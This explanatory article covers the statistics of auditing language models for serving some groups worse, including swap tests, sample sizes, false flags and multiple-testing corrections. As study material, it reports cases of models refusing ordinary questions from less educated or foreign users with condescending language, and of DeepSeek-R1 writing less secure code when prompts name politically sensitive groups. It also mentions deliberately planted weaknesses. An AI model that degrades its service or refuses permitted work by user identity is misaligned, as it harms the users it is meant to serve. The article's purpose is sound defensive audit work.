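# Multiple comparisons when auditors do not know which group a model disfavors

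## Testing whether a model serves one group worse

An audit for unequal service tests whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, does slightly worse work for some users than for others. It might give more wrong answers to users from one country, or write code with more security holes for one company. The cause may be an accident of the training data or a weakness somebody planted on purpose. Either way, the auditor has only the model's answers, most of them fine, and must judge whether a somewhat higher share of bad ones for one group reflects the model or chance. An auditor who does not know which group to suspect has to test many, and each added test makes it more likely that some group the model treats fairly will look disfavored by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

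A candidate group is any group, organisation or combination of traits that the auditor tests because the model might disfavor it. The target is the candidate group that the model actually serves worse.

### The swap test

The basic tool is the swap test. An auditor sends the model a set of tasks with one group named in the prompt, then sends the same tasks with a different group named, or none, and changes nothing else. A person or a second model marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The baseline is the failure rate when the prompt names no candidate group, and a candidate group's gap is its failure rate minus the baseline, in percentage points. Because every group gets the same tasks, a gap cannot arise from one group asking harder questions, as it can when an auditor compares logs from real users.

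CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese laboratory, on 50 coding tasks. The security company varied what the instruction before each task said about whom the code was for. It used 121 versions and ran each task five times with each version. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction didn't mention whom the code was for, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location was irrelevant to every task, so it should not have affected the code from an unbiased model.

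A swap test works best where the right answer is the same for everybody. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about quitting smoking, using twelve user descriptions. GPT-5.5 named prescription medications in 22% of its answers to teenagers and in 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired users. A difference that large hardly needs a statistical test, but US regulators have not approved those drugs for adolescents, so some of the difference may reflect correct advice.

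The auditor also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models gave all identities equal access, but the quality of the interaction differed systematically between identities. An audit that counted only refusals would have passed both models.

### The MIT study of user biographies

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, applied the swap to people instead of organisations. They put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who had little schooling and came from a small Russian village. The questions came from two public datasets, with 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets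 common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered all the questions with biographies and again without one as a control.

Claude 3 Opus had the largest differences. In one comparison, it answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. It refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. In one case it declined to tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, though it answered the same question with no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and in under 1% of those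 to highly educated ones.

Results for the other two models were less consistent. GPT-4 refused almost no one. Its score on the science questions dropped two to three points for less educated users in one set of biographies, but did not drop significantly in another. Country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3 when the user was highly educated, while Claude did worse for Iranian users and, on TruthfulQA, better than the control for Chinese users.

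These are old models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company had released that model in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists several GPT-4 versions for shutdown in October 2026. So the percentages are no guide to the size of any gap in a current model. The general phenomenon has outlived them, though: Yousefi and colleagues collected their answers in April and May 2026, and in five of their six models users who presented themselves as health experts received fewer facts than novices did. (Those user descriptions differed in several ways at once, so expertise may not be the reason.)

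In the MIT study, the researchers chose which groups to test in advance. They could not test every country, so they picked a few where they expected different treatment, partly because of known social prejudices and partly because of patterns they had noticed in earlier use of the same models. This kept the number of statistical comparisons small and gave each one a rationale. It also means the study provides no information about countries where nobody expected different treatment.

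### Whether the name caused the gap

In the MIT study, Llama 3 answered 88.7% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 74.3% with the biography of a less educated American and, oddly, only 67.4% with the biography of a highly educated American. A good part of the drop probably comes from putting any biography before the question, and prejudice against educated Americans is an unlikely explanation.

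In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. They also redid a published analysis of medical triage, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, none of them for gender. With this stricter comparison, they still detected a small, consistent gender bias when models sorted biographies into professors and nurses.

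This objection is weaker against a failure rate than against a count of changed answers. If a rewording makes some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, many answers change but the failure rate stays about the same. In the Llama 3 case, however, the extra text changed the failure rate itself by about 20 points. A careful auditor therefore measures the baseline with neutral wording of about the same length where the group's name would go, preferably in several versions.

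The way the prompt signals the group matters too. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gathered over 24,000 responses from two open models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests written in African American Vernacular English with no stated identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also reports that explicit statements, names and conversation histories shift results by different amounts for the same kind of user. A model that shows no disparity with one signal may therefore show one with another. Organisations are probably easier to test, since a company's name identifies it fairly clearly.

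### One organisation, named in advance

Suppose a model fails on 10% of ordinary tasks and 15% of tasks for one organisation, and an auditor already suspects that the model disfavours that organisation. The example treats the 10% as known, which is reasonable if the auditor has run many thousands of tasks with no organisation named. How many answers with the organisation's name in the prompt does the auditor need to detect the difference?

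Even if a model treats the organisation like everyone else, its failure rate in a finite sample will usually differ from 10% by chance. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate or gap. For a failure rate $p$ measured on $n$ answers, it equals $\sqrt{pq/n}$, where $q = 1 - p$. With 100 answers and a rate of 10%, it is 3 percentage points, so 13 failures would not be unusual. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the standard error.

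The p-value is the probability that a model with no gap would produce a result at least as bad as the one the auditor got. Suppose 36 of 253 answers fail, or 14.2%. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the excess over 10% is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce an excess at least that large a little over 1% of the time. The probability that the model has no gap also depends on how strong the reasons for suspicion were before the test, though people often misread the p-value as that probability.

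The significance level is a threshold that the auditor sets before looking at the results. The auditor flags an organisation if its p-value falls below this threshold. At a level of 5%, an organisation that the model treats normally has a 1 in 20 chance of a false flag. The auditor is looking only for worse service than normal, so the test is one-sided and counts only an excess of failures.

Power is the probability that the test flags a target that exists. Auditors can easily neglect it because an audit that misses a target reports the same result as one with no target to find. With 100 answers, the auditor would flag the organisation if its measured failure rate exceeded about 14.9%. The true rate is 15%, so the audit would miss the target roughly half the time.

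To do better, the auditor needs a cutoff far enough above 10% that a fair model seldom crosses it, and far enough below 15% that the unfair one usually does. Write $p_0$ for the baseline and $p_1$ for the target's failure rate. The cutoff should lie $z_\alpha$ standard errors above $p_0$ and $z_\beta$ standard errors below $p_1$, and the two distances together make up the gap:

$$p_1 - p_0 = z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_0 q_0}{n}} + z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{p_1 q_1}{n}}$$

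Solving for $n$ gives the number of answers:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0 q_0} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1 q_1}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The same formula appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute that applies it to defective products on a factory line. For a 5% one-sided test $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.842, which the same variable exceeds 20% of the time. With the example's numbers:

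$$n = \frac{(1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.357)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 252.2$$

So the auditor needs about 253 answers. The cutoff is then 13.1%, or 34 failures. A fair model would average 25 failures and the unfair one 38. (The formula treats the number of failures as a smooth quantity, although it moves in whole steps. NIST gives a correction that adds one divided by the gap, here 20 answers. The plain figure is close enough for comparing methods.)

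The size of the gap matters far more than any of these refinements. For a baseline of 10%, the same test and the same power, the formula gives:

| Target's failure rate | Gap (percentage points) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 69 |
| 15% | 5 | 253 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 | 954 |
| 11% | 1 | 5,728 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The table also gives the smallest detectable gap for an audit of a given size, which is the smallest true gap the audit would flag with 80% power. With 253 answers, that gap is 5 points, and the audit would most likely miss an organisation served at 11%.

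Scoring errors and repeated tasks both increase the number of answers an auditor needs. CrowdStrike used a language model as its judge, and on 85 answers that a human had also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If a judge in the running example got 9% of answers wrong in each direction, failure rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 17.2% and 21.3%, and the auditor would need about 555 answers instead of 253. Five answers to the same task also provide less evidence than answers to five different tasks, because a model tends to fail a hard task every time. For this reason, Yousefi and colleagues averaged their repeats before testing. Ideally, the 253 answers come from 253 different tasks.

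CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of its instruction. If its 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, the Tibetan control system's gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value near 1.5% if the repeats count as independent. That would be decent evidence if this version had been the only one suspected beforehand, but it was one of 121. The finding is more credible because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and CrowdStrike itself notes that political biases of this sort were fairly easy to anticipate. An auditor with a list of 100 organisations may have no such theme to go on. If the model's failure rate is 15% for one organisation and 10% for the other 99, 253 answers would probably expose the difference, provided the auditor already suspected that organisation. What changes when the auditor does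 not know which of the 100 it is?

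## How searching many groups produces false findings

An auditor with no suspect has to run the 253-answer test on all 100 organisations, which takes 25,300 answers. The target still reaches the cutoff of 34 failures about 80% of the time. But each of the other 99 organisations also reaches it about 5% of the time by chance, so on average about five of them do. Each of these is a false flag, meaning a candidate group that the audit reports as disfavored although the model serves it normally. Nine audits out of ten produce between two and eight false flags. The auditor typically ends up with a list of five or six organisations, at most one of which the model actually disfavors.

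### The family-wise error rate

A test with significance level $\alpha$ leaves a normally served organisation unflagged with probability $1 - \alpha$. If the auditor runs $m$ such tests and luck in one is unrelated to luck in the others, the probability that all of them stay clean is $(1-\alpha)^m$. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in the whole audit:

$$\text{family-wise error rate} = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

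For 100 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. If one organisation is the real target, only 99 tests can produce a false flag, but the chance still rounds to 99.4%. Fourteen tests are enough to push it above one half. An audit of 100 organisations will therefore almost always flag at least one, even if the model treats them all alike, so the presence of a flag is almost no evidence that the model disfavors any of them.

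In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on job applications, loan files and emergency-room cases that differed only in the applicant's name. Three domains, four demographic groups and three question formats made 36 planned comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the models had no bias, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 84%. A small rating advantage for minority applicants had a 95% interval just above zero, which would have counted as a finding if it had been the only test. But none of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

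### The largest chance gap

The auditor could ignore the cutoff and look at whichever organisation did worst. This works only if the organisation the model disfavours did worse than all 99 others, any of which may have done badly by chance.

Chance errors in a failure rate roughly follow a normal distribution. If $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, the largest of $m$ independent errors averages

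$$m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

standard errors. For 100 organisations that comes to about 2.5. With 253 answers each, one standard error is 1.89 percentage points, so the worst innocent organisation looks about 4.7 points worse than it is. The normal curve slightly understates the problem here, because failure counts at a 10% rate have a longer tail upwards than downwards. Working from the exact binomial probabilities, the worst of the 99 averages 38 failures, a gap of 5.0 points. The target, with its true rate of 15%, also averages 38.

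As a result, the target ranks first alone only 47% of the time and ties for first another 6 or 7%. With the same 253 answers, the auditor had an 80% chance of detecting the target when it was the only group suspected.

Textbooks often approximate the largest chance error among $m$ groups by $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$. The share of normal errors above $t$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about one of the $m$ groups should lie beyond the point where $m e^{-t^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $t$ gives the formula. The true share is smaller than $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the formula gives too high a value, especially for small $m$. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared the formula with the exact integral and recommended dropping it unless $m$ is extremely large. For 100 groups, the formula gives 3.03. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate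 approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fitted $(0.2069 \ln\ln m + 0.942)^4$, which gives 2.50 and can be computed on a pocket calculator.

| Innocent groups | Average largest chance error (standard errors) | $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ | Gap with 253 answers each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 4.7 |
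| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 7.3 |

The last column uses the normal approximation. Its values grow slowly with the number of groups. Increasing the number from 100 to 10,000 raises the largest gap due to chance by about half.

### Why the top-ranked gap is too large

A measured gap is the true gap plus a chance error. The organisations with the largest measured gaps tend to have large true gaps, large upward errors, or both, so the top organisation's measured gap probably overstates its true gap, whether or not the model disfavors it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

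In the running example, the top-ranked organisation shows an average gap of about 6.0 points. Its true gap is 5 points about half the time and zero otherwise, which averages 2.5. Even in the audits where the target ranks first alone, its measured gap averages 6.8 points instead of 5, because chance usually has to widen its gap for it to rank above the other 99.

The same thing happens in public rankings of AI models, where the winner's score tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 improvements to the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that.

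The inflation is only 0.9 points, compared with 4.7 in the running example, because most of those 173 models are too far behind the leaders to reach the top by luck. The standard errors are almost the same in both cases, at 1.8 points for a 79% score on 500 tasks. As *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out, the bias is worst when there are many close competitors. An audit with one unknown target is close to the worst case, since the 99 untargeted organisations are exactly tied.

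Summarising an audit by its worst group is also misleading for this reason. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every common summary of unequal performance, including the gap between the best and worst groups, came out too high, even when the simulated model served all groups equally. The error grew with the number of groups, partly because each group got smaller. An auditor who compares 40 languages with 15 age bands could easily conclude that the model discriminates more by language when it doesn't. Lum and colleagues also trained a classifier on US census data. The usual calculation showed clear differences by race and by age in how often the classifier recognised high earners. After correcting for sampling error, they could no longer rule out equal rates.

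When samples are small, a difference between groups can shrink sharply on new data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used 34 properties of questions about long documents to look for patterns in Claude Haiku 4.5's errors. In the first part of the data, questions with one property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, with a p-value of 0.008. On questions they had held back, the difference was 5 points. The difference may still be real, but publishing the first estimate would have overstated it by a factor of about seven.

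### Comparisons that nobody counted

In the formula, $m$ is the number of comparisons, which can be far larger than the number of organisations. Suppose the auditor tries three kinds of task, two quality scores, five wordings and two models, and tests every combination separately. That makes 6,000 comparisons and, at the 5% level, about 300 false flags. If each combination gets 253 answers, the largest chance gap rises to about 7 points. An auditor who then reports only the most striking result, that one organisation was served 7 points worse on one kind of task, hides the other 5,999 comparisons from the reader, perhaps unintentionally.

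Auditors can easily lose count of their comparisons when they use several fairness metrics. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) examined a model that predicts how much medical care patients will use, with 134 yes-or-no attributes that could be analyzed for fairness. For race, 4 of 12 fairness metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against black people. Applying all 12 metrics to all 134 attributes would give 1,608 comparisons, and someone who wanted a particular result could probably find it among them.

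Testing several wordings of a question separately and keeping the worst result can also produce false findings, because a model's answers vary with wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotype statements. Three equivalent wordings of the question produced differing answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for three identical repeats. Averaging over wordings reduces the error from this variation. With 200 answers per model, bias scores differed from the average over all templates and conditions by a mean of 10.6 points when all answers used one template, and by 1.9 points when the answers were spread at random over many templates and conditions. An auditor who splits an organisation's 253 answers across several wordings and computes a single failure rate reduces this error and still makes only one comparison.

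Testing models separately also multiplies the number of comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled their five models for the 36 planned comparisons. Testing each model separately would have required 180.

In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* how undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data raises the rate of false findings. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) gives their headline figure, which is that combining four such practices produced a false positive about 60% of the time at a nominal 5% level. By the formula above, about 18 independent tests would produce the same rate.

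Comparisons are harder to count when the auditor adds groups after seeing the data. Suppose the auditor notices that several shipping companies have high failure rates, defines "shipping companies" as a new candidate group, and tests it on the same answers. If the failures had happened to cluster among banks or universities, the auditor would have tested those instead, so the real number of comparisons includes every grouping the auditor might have noticed. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that in research generally, choices that depend on the data create a multiple comparisons problem even if the researcher runs only one analysis. No formula can give the right $m$, since nobody knows how many patterns would have looked interesting. The auditor can avoid the problem by collecting new answers to test the new group.

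### What correlation changes

The 99.4% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If all 100 tests always gave the same result, the family-wise error rate would be only 5%, but every audit with a false flag would flag all 100 organisations. The average number of false flags per audit is five in both cases, because correlation between tests doesn't change how often each one gives a false flag. Repantis and colleagues note that in their shuffled data, correlation affects the distribution of the largest gap but not the expected number of chance findings above a fixed threshold. In practice, positive correlation concentrates the false flags in fewer audits.

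Giving every organisation the same tasks usefully correlates their failure rates. If the sample contains many hard tasks, every organisation's failure rate rises together, and the ranking is unaffected. When the correlation between any two organisations' rates is $\rho$, only the error they don't share can separate them, and the average largest chance gap is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of one half, it falls from 4.7 points to 3.3. To keep the gaps accurate, the auditor should also measure the baseline on the same tasks.

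In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared two ways of using a fixed number of test questions to pick the best of several model configurations or classifiers. Scoring every candidate on all the questions overstated the winner's performance by a median of 4.9 times less than dividing the questions among the candidates. Much of that difference comes from larger samples. With eight candidates and 64 questions, each candidate answered 64 questions in the first design and 8 in the second. An auditor who pays for each answer, as when querying a language model, would gain less from the first design.

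Mismatched tasks can create a false finding as well as add noise. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran found that a change of wording seemed to shift ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups had received different applications, and when the researchers compared matching applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

### One baseline for every group

The running example treats the 10% baseline as known. If the auditor has to estimate it, the error in that estimate shifts every group's gap by the same amount. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this by re-estimating the common reference value each time their method resamples the data, so that the results for every group include its uncertainty.

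The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the auditor uses $n$ answers per organisation and $n_0$ separate answers for the baseline, and one answer has variance $\sigma^2$. For organisations that the model serves normally, each gap has variance $\sigma^2(1/n + 1/n_0)$, and any two gaps share the part $\sigma^2/n_0$. Their correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{1/n_0}{1/n + 1/n_0} = \frac{n}{n + n_0}$$

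With only 253 baseline answers, the correlation is one half and the standard error of a gap rises from 1.89 to 2.67 points. If the auditor uses that larger standard error, the family-wise error rate falls to about 56%. But audits still average five false flags, so those with at least one average about nine, and roughly 7% of audits flag 20 or more innocent organisations.

Treating the estimated baseline as exact makes false findings more common. Suppose the 253 baseline answers give 8% instead of 10% by ordinary chance. An auditor who keeps the earlier margin of 3.1 points would flag every organisation above 11.1%, including about 28 innocent ones. The ranking of the organisations would not change, because the same baseline is subtracted from every rate. Collecting more baseline answers fixes this with little extra work, because the same answers are used for all 100 organisations. With 2,530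 baseline answers, the correlation between comparisons drops to 9%, and the standard error is only 5% larger than with a known baseline.

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 may have had this problem. Each of the roughly 120 other versions of the instruction got 250 answers. If the baseline did too, and none of those versions had a real effect, the worst of them would still show a gap as large as the Tibetan control system's 8.2 points about one time in four. The similar results for Uyghurs and the Falun Gong are weaker support for a real effect than they seem, because a baseline that was low by chance would raise all of these gaps. Comparing the politically sensitive versions with the neutral ones would settle this, because the baseline error cancels out.

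## Bonferroni and related corrections, and the power they cost

An auditor can prevent most false flags by demanding stronger evidence before flagging any organisation. The more organisations the audit covers, the stronger that evidence has to be. A stricter threshold makes the auditor more likely to miss the organisation the model actually disfavours.

### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest rule. The auditor chooses an acceptable family-wise error rate $\alpha$, divides it by the number of tests $m$, and flags an organisation only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. For 100 organisations and a 5% family-wise rate, the threshold for each test is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

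The proof rests on Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the model serves $m_0$ of the $m$ organisations normally, then

$$P(\text{at least one false flag}) \le m_0 \times \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

The Bonferroni correction does not require the tests to be independent, so it also works when groups overlap or share a baseline. If the tests are independent, the auditor could instead use the exact level $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$, but for 100 tests at $\alpha = 5\%$ that is 0.0513%, barely above Bonferroni's 0.05%.

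In the running example, the average number of false flags drops from five per audit to about 0.05. However, a level of 0.05% puts the cutoff 3.29 standard errors above the baseline instead of 1.645. With 253 answers per organisation, that moves it from 13.1% to 16.2%, which is above the target's true failure rate of 15%. The target now needs bad luck to cross it:

$$\text{power} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.162 - 0.150}{0.0224}\right) \approx 0.30$$

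The same audit had 80% power when the auditor knew which organisation to suspect. Its smallest detectable gap has risen from 5 points to a little over 8. (The normal curve flatters the audit here. By exact binomial probabilities, the auditor needs 43 failures to flag an organisation, and the target reaches that only about 21% of the time. The normal approximation is good enough for comparing methods, so the figures below use it unless stated.)

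The sample-size formula from the single-suspect case shows what it takes to restore 80% power. Replacing 1.645 with 3.29 gives

$$n = \frac{(3.29 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.357)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 663.2$$

So the auditor needs 664 answers for each organisation, about 2.6 times as many as before.

### How the cost grows with the number of groups

| Candidate groups | Level for each test | Answers needed per group |
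|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 253 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 461 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 664 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 862 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 1,058 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 1,442 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of groups, $m$, adds about 200 answers per group. The share of normal errors above $z$ is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting this equal to the Bonferroni threshold $\alpha/m$ gives $z^2 \approx 2\ln(m/\alpha)$, and the required sample grows roughly in proportion to $z^2$. The sample per group therefore grows only with the logarithm of $m$, but the auditor has to collect it for every group.

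*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* uses 10,000 tests as an example and warns that significance at a level of 0.000005 would require an extremely large sample. In the running example, that level requires 1,058 answers, about four times the number for a single test. Whether that is extreme depends mostly on how many answers the single test needs.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test hundreds of thousands of DNA variants for a link to one disease. In a power calculation in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, a significance threshold about 15 times stricter raised the number of patients needed for 80% power by 17%, from 5,270 to 6,160.

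### Holm's procedure

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that has more power than Bonferroni and keeps the same limit on the chance of any false flag. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$. If it is at or below that threshold, the auditor flags that organisation and compares the next p-value with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

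The proof again uses Boole's inequality, which implies that if the model serves $m_0$ organisations normally, all of their p-values exceed $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In that case, when the auditor reaches the first of these organisations in the sorted list, every organisation already flagged is a real target. At least $m_0$ organisations therefore remain, so the threshold at this step is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The organisation's p-value is larger than that, so the procedure stops before it flags anyone falsely.

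The relaxed thresholds help only when there are several targets. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have no effect, four have effects of 6 standard errors and two have effects of 3. Bonferroni detects both of the 3-standard-error effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure does so 57% of the time, because the four large effects are tested first against the strictest thresholds, which leaves looser ones for the other two. When only one of 100 organisations is a target, there are no larger effects to test before it, so it has to pass at 0.05%, as under Bonferroni, and the power stays at 30%.

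Holm also discusses comparing many treatments with one control, which resembles comparing many organisations with one estimated baseline. Dunnett's test accounts for the error these comparisons share because they use the same control. For nine treatments and a control, with four observations each, it sets the cutoff at 2.54 standard errors, compared with 2.71 for Bonferroni. For 100 organisations and a baseline measured on only 253 answers, the same adjustment lowers the cutoff from 3.29 standard errors to about 3.05. But measuring the baseline on so few answers raises the standard error of each gap from 1.89 points to 2.67, so the cutoff rises from 6.2 points to 8.1, which is another reason to collect more baseline answers.

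### Comparing with the largest gap in shuffled data

Bonferroni assumes the worst about how the tests depend on each other. A permutation method due to Westfall and Young measures the dependence from the data instead. If all 100 organisations get the same tasks, an auditor could apply it like this:

1. For each task, shuffle the organisations' names among the 100 answers.
2. Recompute every organisation's failure rate and record the largest gap from the average of all organisations.
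3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Flag each organisation whose real gap is larger than 95% of the recorded largest gaps.

If the names make no difference to the model, the real data are equivalent to one more shuffle, and their largest gap exceeds the cutoff at most 5% of the time. According to Bioconductor, a software project for genetics, comparing raw statistics this way assumes they all have the same distribution when there is no effect. This assumption holds here because every organisation gets the same number of answers to the same tasks.

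A guarantee for audits that do contain a target also requires that real effects not change the distribution of the unaffected tests' p-values. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) call this condition subset pivotality in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. Shuffling names among 100 organisations violates it slightly, because the target's extra failures are spread across all of them. With one target, the overall failure rate is 10.05% instead of 10%, so the error is negligible. It would matter if the model served many organisations badly.

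The power the method recovers depends on how correlated the organisations' results are. If they are independent, it recovers none, and the cutoff stays at 43 failures, as in an exact Bonferroni test. If shared tasks give the failure rates a correlation of one half, the cutoff falls from 6.2 points to about 4.4 and the power rises to roughly 65%. That gain comes from comparing organisations task by task, and a Bonferroni correction applied to the same comparisons would have about the same power.

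The advantage over Bonferroni is clearer when many tests nearly repeat each other. Suppose the auditor grades every answer with ten quality scores that almost always agree. The resulting 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 100. Meinshausen and colleagues analyze the extreme case where the tests form $B$ blocks and all tests in a block agree perfectly. The correct level is then about $\alpha/B$ instead of $\alpha/m$. In this example it would be 0.05% instead of 0.005%, which reduces the required sample from 862 answers per organisation to 664.

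Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that the method's threshold approaches the least strict single threshold that still controls the family-wise error rate. This result holds when there are very many tests, real effects are rare and the blocks of related tests are not too large. An auditor who wants to do better would have to combine evidence across organisations.

### Omnibus tests

An omnibus test checks whether any organisation differs from the baseline, without identifying which one. In the best-known version, the chi-square test, the auditor divides each organisation's gap from the baseline by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If none of 100 organisations differs from the baseline, the total averages 100 and exceeds 124.3 about 5% of the time.

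A target shifted by $\delta$ standard errors adds $\delta^2$ to the chi-square total on average. For 80% power, $\delta^2$ must be about 40.6, which is a shift of about 6.4 standard errors. The largest-gap test, which is what Bonferroni amounts to here, reaches the same power with a shift of $3.29 + 0.84 = 4.13$ standard errors. In the running example, the chi-square test would need roughly 1,500 answers per organisation, more than twice as many as Bonferroni.

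The chi-square test does badly because it adds up the chance errors of the 99 organisations the model does not disfavor along with the target's gap. This total varies by about 14 between audits even with no target. With 253 answers, the target's gap is 2.65 standard errors, which adds only its square, about 7, to the total.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that the difference widens as the number of groups $m$ grows. If only one group is shifted, the shift must grow like $m^{1/4}$ for the chi-square test to detect it, but only like $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ for the largest-gap test. With 10,000 groups, 80% power requires a shift of about 19 standard errors for the chi-square test and about 5.3 for the largest-gap test.

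The chi-square test is more powerful than the largest-gap test when the model serves many groups slightly worse. If 50 of the 100 organisations each had a gap of one standard error, the chi-square test would detect a problem about 90% of the time, and the largest-gap test only 44%. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the chi-square approach is essentially optimal when the number of affected groups is at least about the square root of the total. An auditor who suspects broad prejudice should use the chi-square test, but it would not identify which groups to investigate.

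### The detection boundary

Another way to pool the evidence is to count the significant results. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) starts with the statistician John Tukey's story of a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is larger than chance would explain, and called this higher criticism. Donoho and Jin extended the idea by checking the count at every significance level and taking the largest standardized excess.

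In the running example, counting flags at the 5% level is almost no use for telling whether there is a target. An audit with no target produces five flags on average, give or take 2.2, and adding the target raises the average only to 5.75.

Donoho and Jin analyse how large an effect has to be before any test can detect it. Translated to an audit, suppose $m^{1-\beta}$ of $m$ groups are targets, and each is shifted by $\sqrt{2r\ln m}$ standard errors. A larger $\beta$ means rarer targets and a larger $r$ means bigger gaps. As $m$ grows, reliable detection becomes possible only if $r$ exceeds

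$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{for } \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{for } \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

This is the detection boundary. Below it, even the best test for a known number and size of targets does no better than guessing. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary and requires neither the number nor the size. The second formula gives the largest-gap test's limit for all $\beta$, so that test matches the best possible test when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, which for 100 groups means about three targets or fewer. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, has the same limit as the largest-gap test.

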